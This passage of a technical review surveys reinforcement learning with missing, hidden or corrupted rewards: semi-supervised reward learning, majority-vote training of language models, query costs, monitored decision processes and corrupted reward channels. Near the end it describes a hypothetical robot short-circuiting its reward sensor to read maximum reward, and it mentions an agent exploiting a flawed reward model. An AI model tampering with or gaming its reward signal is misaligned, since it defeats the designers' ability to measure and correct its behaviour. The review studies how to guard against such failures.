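| Reach a target with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, an arm had to find its target from a camera image. S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%, compared with 100% when the true reward was available everywhere.

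On the obstacle and arm tasks, reward regression did worse than ignoring the unlabelled settings. Extra unlabelled experience helps only if the predicted rewards are good enough, and a network fitted to a low obstacle evidently didn't predict rewards well around a high one. S3G partly avoided this problem because it kept revising the reward function while the agent practised in the new settings.

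The last column also shows that an agent with full access to the reward doesn't necessarily perform best. On the obstacle task, it succeeded only 36% of the time. The researchers attributed S3G's advantage to better shaping, but part of it may come from extra practice. S3G used 550 samples on that task, 300 of them unlabelled, while the agent with the true reward used 250. On the arm task, S3G used 1,100 samples and the agent with the true reward used 300.

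### Labelling a log that nobody can add to

An offline agent learns from a fixed log of past episodes and doesn't act during training. Developers use this approach where trial and error is slow or dangerous, as in healthcare. However, the agent can't try out a behaviour it has overrated and find out that it fails.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) studied this case with a simulated robot arm that worked from camera images. Its four tasks were putting an object into a box, inserting one object into another, sliding an object and stacking a banana. Each log held about 8,000 episodes, half of which were available for learning the reward. The true reward was 1 at any step where the task was solved and 0 otherwise.

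The experiments used two kinds of labels. In one version, the labels identified 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, but did not show when in each episode the success happened. In the other, the learner had only 16 to 47 successful episodes, with the reward marked at every step.

Konyushkova and colleagues assigned a reward of zero to every step of the unlabelled episodes and trained a network on these together with the labelled ones. Some of the zeros were wrong, since the unlabelled episodes included successes, but most steps in the log did earn nothing. Because the network was also trained on genuine successes, it could recognise similar steps elsewhere and give them a higher reward when it relabelled the whole log. When the researchers skipped the network and trained the arm directly on the assigned zeros, it did worse on two tasks than an arm that imitated the successful episodes.

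The learner with no information about timing needed an extra step. The researchers first guessed that success began at a fixed point in each successful episode. They then split the episodes in half, trained a network on each half, and used each network to revise the labels in the other half. After several rounds, the agents depended less on how good the initial guess was.

Simply imitating the successful episodes earned the arm between a third and two thirds of what it earned when trained with true rewards. The best methods with either kind of label came close to the true-reward score. With step-by-step labels, a reward model trained only on the labelled episodes sometimes failed to beat imitation, and adding the unlabelled episodes closed most of the gap to the true-reward score. With those episodes included, even eight times as many annotations made little difference.

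The step-by-step labels used for training covered roughly 1% of the episodes available for reward learning. That figure leaves out another 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers labelled to choose among candidate reward models, more than they used to train them. The total is still below 3%. A larger difference from the 2016 proposal is that the training labels all came from successful episodes, so somebody had to know which episodes had succeeded.

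The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the labels. The main experiments used CRR, an algorithm that learns to imitate actions in the log and gives more weight to those that seem to lead to high reward. It performed nearly as well with a learned reward as with the true one. Another algorithm, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suggested that CRR tolerated errors because it used the predicted reward only to weight actions already in the log, so it couldn't learn to favor an overrated action that nobody had taken.

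### New labels for new behaviour

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni et al., 2022) tested the opposite case, in which the agent moves far from its original data. Each agent built a molecule through 40 small changes, and the reward came from a formula for a chemical property, such as how closely the molecule resembles a drug. The researchers first trained a reward model on about 134,000 small molecules whose properties were known. One agent used this model unchanged. For another, the researchers chose 400 molecules every 500 episodes on which three copies of the model disagreed, added their true values to the data, and retrained the model.

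The second agent performed about as well as one that received the true reward every time. It used about 4,000 true values during training, 2% of the number of predictions it used (200,000). The agent with the unchanged model found molecules that scored high under the model but not under the true formula. On another task, which allowed only five changes to an existing molecule, updating the model made no clear difference, apparently because the agent stayed close to the molecules the model had been trained on.

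The 2% figure shows that a small supply of new labels can keep a decent reward model accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. It doesn't show that 4,000 labels are enough to learn the reward from scratch, because it excludes the 134,000 labels in the starting data.

### When the missing rewards are really zeros

*Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) uses similar language for a different problem. It considers Atari games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and treats every step with a reward of zero as unlabelled. The zeros are correct and the agent can see them, but they don't indicate which steps helped it reach the next reward.

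Their method gives some of these steps a reward anyway. A network compares each zero-reward step with steps that did earn a reward, and if it is confident enough in a match, it assigns the same reward. To learn from the zero-reward steps, it makes two altered copies of each, one slightly changed and one heavily changed, and learns to give both the same answer. The technique comes from image recognition, where a slightly blurred picture of a cat should still count as a cat.

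Across five Atari games, the method got higher best scores than an earlier approach that learned only from the steps with points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best score was nearly twice as high. But the best score is the highest the agent has reached so far in training, so one lucky episode can raise it for the rest of the run. It also varied a lot, with an average of 167 and a standard deviation of 104 in one set of three runs of Montezuma's Revenge.

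These results suggest that semi-supervised techniques can help an agent work out which steps deserve credit. The results are weak evidence about learning with hidden rewards, because Li and colleagues did not hide any from their agents.

### Language models and problems without answers

Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each problem is a short episode. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the final answer with a stored correct one, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, the program runs a set of tests on the solution instead. Supplying correct answers or tests is expensive in specialised fields, so researchers have tried training on problems that have neither.

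One widely used substitute for the withheld rewards is a majority vote. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains models this way. The vote acts as a reward model that needs no labels, and it works as long as the model's most common answer is usually right.

Rewarding agreement with the majority can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five of eight solutions end in 12 and only three end in 15. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation to get an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution. If solutions are rewarded for matching the correct answer, each one ending in 15 gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each one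 ending in 12 gets −0.77. If they are rewarded for matching the majority answer instead, the signs flip, so each 15 gets −1.29 and each 12 gets +0.77. Training then makes 12 more common, so the next vote favors it more heavily and 15 is less likely to appear at all.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed this process in three Qwen3 models. Training on majority votes improved the models' mathematics at first, but then their performance fell rapidly. The share of correct votes had been dropping before the collapse. When the researchers used the true answers to identify problems with wrong votes and left those problems out, performance stayed stable, which indicates that the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

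Providing correct answers to some problems helps, but simply adding unlabelled problems to the labelled ones helps very little. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems with answers and 3,000 without. Rewarding confident solutions to the unlabelled problems raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by only 0.6 percentage points over training on the labelled problems alone. The paper's own method raised it by 3.2 points, to 42.6%, which implies that the labelled problems alone gave about 39.4%. That is higher than the 38.3% reached by the best method without any labels, which trained on 45,000 problems.

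TraPO selects which majority votes to trust based on how they change during training. For each labelled problem, it records the share of correct solutions in every round, perhaps 30%, then 50%, then 70%. For each unlabelled problem, it records the share of solutions that agree with the majority answer. If that sequence has a similar shape to the average sequence for labelled problems, TraPO adds the unlabelled problem to the training. At first, only labelled problems affect the model.

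This test of correctness is indirect, because a wrong answer would pass if its share grew at the same pace as correct answers' shares do elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens too rarely to cancel the benefit, at least in mathematics and with a model that is already fairly good at it. Models in the Qwen2.5-Math family can also improve when trained on random rewards, so a gain of a few points isn't clear proof that a model learned from the content of its labels.

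In a larger run, TraPO used 4,000 problems with answers and 12,000 without, and outperformed a model trained on 45,000 problems with answers. Yang and colleagues describe this as using 10% of the labels, which is accurate relative to the full collection, but a quarter of the problems in the run had answers. Oddly, fewer problems and fewer answers produced a better model, so the choice of problems may itself have helped. Training on the same 16,000 problems with answers for all of them would be a cleaner comparison.

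Wang and colleagues let the system choose which answers to look up, for at most 20% of the training problems. They found that some answers are much more useful than others. In the example above, looking up the answer reverses the training signal for all eight solutions. If no solution had been correct, all eight would have a true reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the answer would only remove a harmful signal. Looking up an answer is most useful when the model is usually wrong but sometimes right.

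The system can't know this before seeing the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict it from features such as the length of the solutions and the spread of final answers. The first estimates whether a vote is right, and the system keeps the most reliable votes. The second estimates how much a correct answer would change the training signal on the other problems. The system looks up the answers with the highest estimates and drops the rest. On mathematics and logic problems, the method did consistently better than TTRL and substantially narrowed the gap to training with every answer.

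In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used the true answers to identify the most valuable labels. Training with these labels prevented the collapse, but using the same number chosen at random, or by the spread of the model's answers, did not. The most valuable labels also gave strong gains when the model trained on those problems alone, so some of the benefit of a mixed method may come from well-chosen labels rather than the unlabelled problems. Wang and colleagues judged each method by its best point during training. A developer needs further correct answers to find that point, and a method can score well by this standard even if it collapses afterwards.

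### Is one label in ten enough?

None of these researchers ran the experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which the agent sees rewards on only a random 10% of episodes in cartpole, pendulum swing-up or Atari games. If anyone else has published it, the result hasn't become a standard reference. The closest studies used comparisons instead of rewards, chose what to label rather than labeling at random, or started from logged data that already contained successes.

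Existing experiments give a partial answer. In simulated robot control, agents with reward labels on far less than 10% of their experience have performed nearly as well as agents with full reward. Christiano and colleagues' agents did the same in some Atari games but not in others. They fell short in Space Invaders, where Amodei and colleagues had hoped a few well-chosen frames would be enough. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues' method performed worse with 20% of the answers than full supervision did. Yang and colleagues reported a better result, but their comparison was between different sets of problems.

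How well an agent learns depends largely on how well it can predict its reward, and the size of this effect can be roughly calculated when labels are random. Suppose an agent sees the return on a random tenth of its episodes and wants to estimate the average return of its current policy. It can average its predicted returns over all episodes, then correct the result by the average prediction error on the labelled ones. If its predictions account for a share ρ² of the variation in returns, and it fitted them on other episodes, the variance of this estimate is 10 − 9ρ² times what it would be if the agent saw every return.

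The factor is 10 when the predictions are useless, the same as if the agent discarded the unlabelled episodes. It falls to 5.5 when the predictions account for half the variation, 1.9 when they account for 90%, and 1.09 when they account for 99%. An agent therefore needs very good predictions before a tenth of the labels is nearly as informative as all of them. In cartpole, it can get them easily by counting steps. Good predictions are much harder to get in a game where points depend on small details of the screen.

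The percentage of episodes labeled can also mislead, because a reward model needs a certain number of labels regardless of how many episodes there are. A tenth of 200 episodes is 20 labels, which may be too few to learn even a simple rule. A tenth of 200,000 is 20,000 labels, nearly four times as many as the comparisons Christiano and colleagues collected from people for an Atari game. Agents that need a very long time to learn the controls can often learn without most of their labels, because learning what earns reward is the smaller part of their task.

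Finally, the labels have to cover the agent's behaviour late in training as well as early. Labelling at random throughout training ensures this. The Pong agent with only early labels and the molecule builder with an unchanged reward model both went wrong because labelling stopped while their behaviour kept changing. Majority voting has this weakness more severely, because each wrong vote makes the next more likely to be wrong and there are no outside labels to correct the errors.

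## When should an agent pay to see its reward?

An agent that requests its own labels, as in the second version of the 2016 proposal, has to decide whether the next label is worth requesting. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) treats this decision as a problem in its own right, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see its reward. Seeing the reward incurs a fixed query cost, *c*. The agent's objective is the total of all its rewards, seen and unseen, minus its query costs. Unlike Christiano's penalty on episodes and labels, this total also counts reward lost while learning, so bad actions and unnecessary queries both reduce it.

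### What a query cost does to regret

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and picks one in every round. Regret is the amount the player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. With a query cost, it is

Regret = E[Σ(μ\* − *R*ₜ + *cQ*ₜ)],

where the sum runs over *n* rounds, μ\* is the best arm's average reward, *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the player pays to see that reward and 0 otherwise.

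The best possible worst-case regret over *n* rounds grows in proportion to *n*^(1/2) when every reward is visible, and to *n*^(2/3) when there is a query cost. Ignoring constant factors, that is a regret of 100 versus 464 over 10,000 rounds, and 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million.

Krueger and colleagues trace the difference to arms that are nearly equal. If two arms differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the observations lose about 1/Δ in total. A player who skips them and settles on the wrong arm loses Δ*n*. The hardest gap is Δ = *n*^(−1/2), where these two losses both equal *n*^(1/2). With a query cost, each observation costs *c* however close the arms are, for a total of *c*/Δ². That equals Δ*n* when Δ = (*c*/*n*)^(1/3), and the loss is then *c*^(1/3)*n*^(2/3).

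The best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good, so the only hard part is choosing when to stop. If a query isn't worth making in this round, it won't be in the next, because the player has learned nothing new and has one round fewer in which to use the answer.

### Why the usual exploration rules never ask

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by optimism. They give each action the highest value it could plausibly have, take the action that looks best, and lower the estimate if the result is worse than expected. But paying to see an action's reward is always worse, by exactly *c*, than taking the same action without paying, so an optimistic agent never queries, however high its estimates are.

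Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. It samples one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that world were the true one, and an agent that already knew the rewards would have no reason to query them. Random queries don't help an ordinary value-learning agent either, because it learns that each action is worth *c* less with a query than without one, and stops querying.

A more careful agent could estimate how much one more observation would improve its later choices, and pay if that exceeds *c*. This rule usually makes it stop too soon. Suppose one arm has given a reward in 14 of 20 observed rounds and another in 10 of 20. One more success would raise the second arm's record only to 11 of 21, so the next observation can't change the agent's choice and has no value on its own. Fifty more observations might well change it, so the agent has to value a whole run of queries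 at once. Calculating that value exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of rounds and arms grows.

### Six arms and 10,000 rounds

One of Krueger and colleagues' test problems has six arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. One arm averages 0.7, another 0.5, and the other four 0.4. The game lasts 10,000 rounds, and each query to see a reward costs 2. Seeing every reward would cost 20,000, nearly three times the 7,000 that perfect play earns. Choosing an arm at random and staying with it would earn about 2,300 less than perfect play on average.

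Two hundred queries cost 400. A player that skips them and commits to the second-best arm loses 0.2 per round, or 1,960 over the 9,800 rounds that would have followed the queries. A query can therefore be worth making even when it costs nearly three times the best arm's average payout, because the player uses the answer thousands of times.

The same arithmetic gives a rough point at which to stop querying. A player that divides 200 queries evenly among the arms also loses about 47 by pulling the worse ones. It then picks a wrong arm about 6% of the time, which adds roughly 140 to its average loss. Another 200 queries would cost 400 and could save at most that 140.

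The player doesn't know the true averages, so it can't do this sum in advance. Krueger and colleagues proposed an approximation called the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates *m*, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The player pays for a query only if

*c* × *m* < α × (expected loss from committing to the current best arm now),

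where α is a setting that the designer chooses. For an arm with *T* observations and an estimated shortfall of Δ, the number of queries is about 2((*T* + 1)Δ)². The square appears because the arm has to make up (*T* + 1)Δ points by luck, and a lucky streak of a given size takes about the square of that many rounds to build up.

With 20 observations and a shortfall of 0.2, *m* is 36, and overturning the evidence would cost 72. At α = 1, the player continues only if its expected loss from committing now exceeds 72. After 40 observations with the same shortfall, *m* is 135 and the threshold is 270.

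In tests with query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did reasonably well at both costs. Some alternatives ignored the query cost and did badly when it was high. On the six-armed problem, the rule had slightly lower regret than a standard bandit algorithm with a stopping time fixed in advance. Its results also depended much less on α than the standard algorithm's did on the stopping time. This matters because a designer can't try many settings when every trial uses up expensive feedback.

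### States that aren't worth asking about

Some rewards can't affect any decision. Every chess game begins from the same position, so a reward attached to that position would add the same amount to every strategy's score. Krueger and colleagues built the long-Y environment around this point. The agent walks along a corridor that forks at the end, and only the two states after the fork are worth querying, because the agent passes through all the others whatever it does.

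For each state, their method compared two simulated agents, one that knew the state's reward and one that didn't. It set the number of queries to

(episodes remaining × improvement per episode) / *c*,

multiplied by an adjustable constant. If knowing a reward would improve the score by 0.01 per episode, with 4,000 episodes left and a query cost of 10, the agent queries that state four times. For a state in the corridor, the improvement is zero and so is the number of queries.

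As expected, this method did better in the long-Y than methods that queried every state equally often. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, it earned more reward than those methods but did worse overall because it queried too much. An agent that never queried did remarkably well on that chain when the query cost was high, probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs about rewards were optimistic. Krueger and colleagues warned against treating these experiments as a rigorous comparison.

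The long-Y also shows how active reinforcement learning differs from value learning. The best agent here requests only the information that could change its own behaviour, rather than trying to find out what the designer wants in general, so it may finish with very incomplete knowledge of the reward. If the designer later adds a way around the corridor, the agent won't know whether to take it.

### Searching through future beliefs

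In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) tried to estimate the long-term value of queries directly. They treated the agent's beliefs as part of its state, so a query moves the agent to a better-informed state. Their agent simulates many possible futures, each based on a different guess about the true rewards, and averages the results to decide what to do next.

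An existing algorithm of this kind, BAMCP, almost never queried. In its simulations, a simple learner chose the later actions, and that learner was trained only on rewards from the agent's real queries. Before the first real query, what a simulated query revealed didn't affect those later actions, so queries looked worthless and the agent made none. Schulze and Evans' version, BAMCP++, lets the learner improve within each simulation. It also averages several simulations before deciding whether to explore a choice further, so one unlucky result is less likely to rule out a query.

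On a two-armed bandit with payout rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ usually earned about as much as a player who always chose the better arm and made three queries. BAMCP did little better than a random player. Even BAMCP++ needed a lot of computation. After 100,000 simulations of a 15-round game, it still wrongly rated not querying as the better first move, because a query is worth its cost only if the player then uses the information well, which most simulated players fail to do.

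Schulze and Evans also compared BAMCP++ with two rules that need less computation, using small random environments and corridors with a fork. First-N queries the reward for each action the first *N* times the agent takes it, and the mind-changing rule is a version of the rule from Krueger and colleagues. The table gives average total returns after subtracting query costs. The maximum return in the forked corridors is 30 or 50, depending on the number of episodes.

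| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing rule | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early fork, longer version, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, longer version, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Tree search did best on the random environments and the shorter runs. On the longest task it fell well behind, because the number of possible futures grew enormously while the number of simulations per step stayed at 200,000. First-N wastes queries on states that don't matter, but over a long run the waste is a small part of the total. First-N also had an advantage in these tests because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of *N* suited them all.

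### The monitor as part of the world

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty. But the person who judges a household robot may be out, or the sensor in the kitchen may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general model with two parts, an environment and a monitor. The environment has the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward at a given step, and has its own states, actions and rewards.

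At each step, the agent takes one action in the environment and one in the monitor. The environment generates a reward *r*ᴱ, and the monitor generates a reward *r*ᴹ, which is often negative, as when the robot is penalized for using a sensor. The agent always sees *r*ᴹ, but it may see the symbol ⊥ ("unobservable") in place of *r*ᴱ. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of *r*ᴱ + *r*ᴹ over all steps, whether or not it saw *r*ᴱ. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has an "ask" action that always reveals *r*ᴱ and gives a monitor reward of −*c*.

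The symbol ⊥ serves the same purpose as the blank that a wrapper sends for an unlabelled episode. If a robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives ⊥, but the spill still counts against it, so it gains nothing by avoiding the owner. The robot still has to estimate the missing reward.

Whether it can do so depends on which rewards it can see. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent could ever observe. In an unsolvable problem, no such policy exists. For example, if the robot can never see a reward in the bedroom, it can't tell whether the owner wants the bedroom cleaned or left alone. A problem is hopeless if every policy is best under some reward function that fits, as when the agent never sees any reward.

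Parisi and colleagues proved that a form of value learning with a reward model eventually finds the best policy for solvable problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof requires that the agent can keep returning to every situation, that each environment reward is visible at least some of the time, and that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

### The button and the coins

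*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of how optimism fails in such a world. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large one at the other. The agent can see a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button. If the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, a large coin ten steps away is still worth about nine times as much as the small one.

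An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are extremely valuable. It goes to the left one because it is closer, collects it, and sees ⊥. This doesn't contradict its estimate, so it goes left again in the next episode. Pushing the button would correct the mistake, but the agent never pushes it because it expects the same reward without the penalty. In an ordinary corridor, where the coins' values are visible, the same agent would soon learn that the left coin is small and try the other end.

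More frequent rewards don't necessarily help. Suppose every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin, which should guide the agent to the right. The optimistic agent still takes the left coin because that ends the episode sooner and so avoids further penalties.

Parisi and colleagues solved this by separating exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. At step *t*, it finds the least-tried combination, with count *N*, and goes to try it if (log *t*)/*N* is above a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action it thinks is best. With a threshold of 1, the agent makes sure it has tried every combination about 9 times by step 10,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes a shrinking share of its time.

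The agent learns a separate set of values, called a successor function, for reaching each combination. It does this by giving itself a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere. It can always see this reward because it generates it, so it will eventually push the button, whatever it believes about the coins.

The researchers tested the method in small grids with coins, quicksand and toxic clouds, and in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. They combined these with five monitors. One hid nonzero rewards at random half of the time. The others required the agent to accept a 0.2 penalty to ask for the reward, to switch monitoring on with a button, to find whichever of several experts was available, or to perform a sequence of penalized actions in the right order. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs of every combination.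 Its five rivals included optimistic agents and agents that gave themselves bonuses for trying new things. Plain optimism worked very well when every reward was visible and actions had predictable results, but it stopped working well even when rewards were just hidden at random half of the time.

These scores come from pausing training and testing the agent's current best policy, so they leave out the reward the agent gave up for monitoring while it learned. Krueger and colleagues' regret measure counts every query. By that measure, a method that tries everything equally often, including states like those in the long-Y's corridor, might score much worse. The results do show that the agent ends up with the right policy, which the other methods often failed to do however much reward they gave up for monitoring.

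### When to give up on seeing a reward

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) addresses rewards that stay hidden whatever the agent does. Optimism fails differently here, because the agent keeps returning to the same place to look for a reward it can never see. The paper's solution is to treat any reward the agent has never seen as the lowest possible one. The resulting policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it does as well as possible if every permanently hidden reward is as low as it could be.

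If the agent made the same pessimistic assumption too early, it would avoid rewards that are merely hard to see. It therefore sets aside some episodes in which it ignores what the rewards are worth and tries to make each unseen one appear at least once. After *N* failed attempts, its upper estimate of the chance that a reward will appear is 1 − e^(−β/*N*), where β sets the required confidence. With β = 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 5% after 59. In the tests, the number of these episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. In the remaining episodes, the agent applied the pessimistic assumption to any reward it still hadn't seen.

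Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first upper bound on how long learning takes in a monitored process. The bound applies to the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the minimax policy, and it is inversely proportional to ρ, the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time can thus make learning take 20 times as long as one that always works. They showed that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ in a simpler bandit setting.

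Their main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose reward of −10 is never visible. The agent loses 0.2 for each step the monitor is on. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden cells, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. When the researchers gave it the monitor's rules in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps. The 2024 exploration method kept entering the hidden cells because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and it never saw anything to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that starting that method with pessimistic estimates would eventually fix this. Across 48 combinations of environments and monitors taken from the 2024 work, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

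Pessimism works well in Bottleneck because the hidden cells are as bad as possible. Kazemipour and colleagues show how it can fail with an example in which an agent chooses between visible gold bars and an action that might lead to a snake or a treasure chest, but whose result it can never see. Their agent takes the gold even if the hidden result is the treasure. With Bottleneck's values, this mistake loses 0.9 in every episode, and the agent never discovers it.

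The caution is more reasonable when the stakes are higher. If *p* is the probability of treasure, the hidden action is better on average when *p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0.1, so the agent should be at least 92% sure of treasure before it takes the risk. If the worst result were −1 instead of −10, 55% would be enough, and if it were 0, 10% would be enough. The minimax rule ignores *p*, so it makes most sense when the worst result is a disaster or when the agent has no basis for estimating *p*.

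An agent can also lose a lot of reward while learning that an action's reward is permanently hidden. With β = 3, it has to take the action 59 times with the monitor on to bring its estimate down to 5%. If the hidden reward is −10, the agent loses 590 points that it never sees, and scores measured after training don't include that loss. The designer of a physical robot would probably do better to specify in advance which places have no monitoring.

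### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

So far, the agent has treated each situation separately, so it learns nothing about a plant in the bedroom from watering one in the hall. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) replaced the separate entries for each situation with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. It gets 1 point for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The room has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, far too many to list.

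In the first test, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a reward model soon learned the task and stopped asking. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero kept asking constantly. Watering a dry plant appeared to it to be worth 0.8 with a request and nothing without one, as if the request produced the reward. A third robot, which learned only from the steps with visible rewards, kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

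In the second test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because watering plants in the right half could be forbidden. The robot still watered plants about equally well in both halves. A robot following a strict minimax rule would assume a reward of −1 for anything it did in the right half, so it would stay out and let half the plants dry up. That caution would be a poor choice, because the plants on both sides look the same and the designer does want them watered.

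In the third test, the same ability led to mistakes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti, which lose the robot a point when watered, but only in the half without monitoring. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though its input represented them differently. They call this overgeneralisation and define it formally in a revised version of the paper (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026), where they argue that guessing hidden rewards works only when the agent's input, its network and the pattern of rewards fit together. The robot had the same kind of evidence in the second and third tests and generalised from it in the same way. It was right about the plants but wrong about the cacti because of a fact about the unmonitored half that it could not check.

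Their remedy falls between trusting the reward model and assuming the worst. They trained 500 reward models on the visible rewards, starting each from different random values so that the models would tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about strange ones. They repeatedly draw *N* of these models and train the policy to improve its average score under the *k* that rate it lowest. The robot isn't cautious when *k* equals *N*, and it is very cautious when *k* = 1 and *N* is large.

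In the last test, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. The most cautious robot, with *k* = 1 and *N* = 10, watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 16% more often than a robot that used a single reward model. The single-model robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant an average of four times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. The average of four is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8. This type accounts for nearly all of the drop in watering unfamiliar plants, since the single-model robot rarely or never watered the others.

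This kind of caution gives up much less reward than the minimax rule, because the robot still cares for plants it recognises. It also requires some experience of things going wrong, which the robot got here from visible cacti that shouldn't have been watered. In the third test, it had never seen a plant that shouldn't be watered when dry, so its reward models might all have made the same wrong prediction. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also measured caution by how seldom the robot watered unfamiliar plants. If those plants needed water, the same figures would mean that the robot was letting them die.

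## Can a few trusted rewards correct a signal that is wrong?

Parisi and colleagues' proof assumes that the monitor never shows a false reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn when some of the rewards it sees are false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. They proved that no agent can cope with every possible fault of this kind, but that an agent can work out the true reward if it gets enough evaluations in places where its sensors work. They judged semi-supervised reinforcement learning to be one of the safest ways to provide these evaluations.

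### True and observed rewards

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has finitely many states and actions. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*\*(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C*ₛ turns this into the reward the agent observes:

*R*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*\*(*s*)).

*C*ₛ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. The observed reward in a state is the same on every visit, so the robot can't correct the error by going back to the shower.

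Regret in this model is the maximum true reward any policy could collect in *t* steps, minus the true reward the agent collects. The agent knows a set of worlds it might be in, but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world in the set.

### Why no agent can correct every kind of corruption

Suppose the set combines every possible true reward function with every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem states that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

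1. Take any world and replace each true reward *R*\*(*s*) with 1 − *R*\*(*s*). Change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
2. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts in the same way. If it collects a total true reward of *G* in the original world, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror world.
3. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then *t* − *m*.
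4. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror world. These add up to *M* − *m*, whatever the agent does.
5. In at least one of the two worlds, then, its regret is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Since *M* − *m* is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the world where this is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In another, they are 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 80 in the second, and a robot that always showers has the reverse. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 40 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

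Everitt and colleagues didn't find the theorem surprising, because arbitrary corruption leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that any method for correcting a false reward depends on an assumption about how the reward goes wrong.

### Why a limit on corruption isn't enough

Their own assumption is that some states are safe and that at most *q* of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. A state is safe if the designers have made sure the observed reward is correct there, for instance because the robot is back in the lab. The assumption doesn't limit the size of the errors, since a shower that is worth nothing can produce the maximum reward reading.

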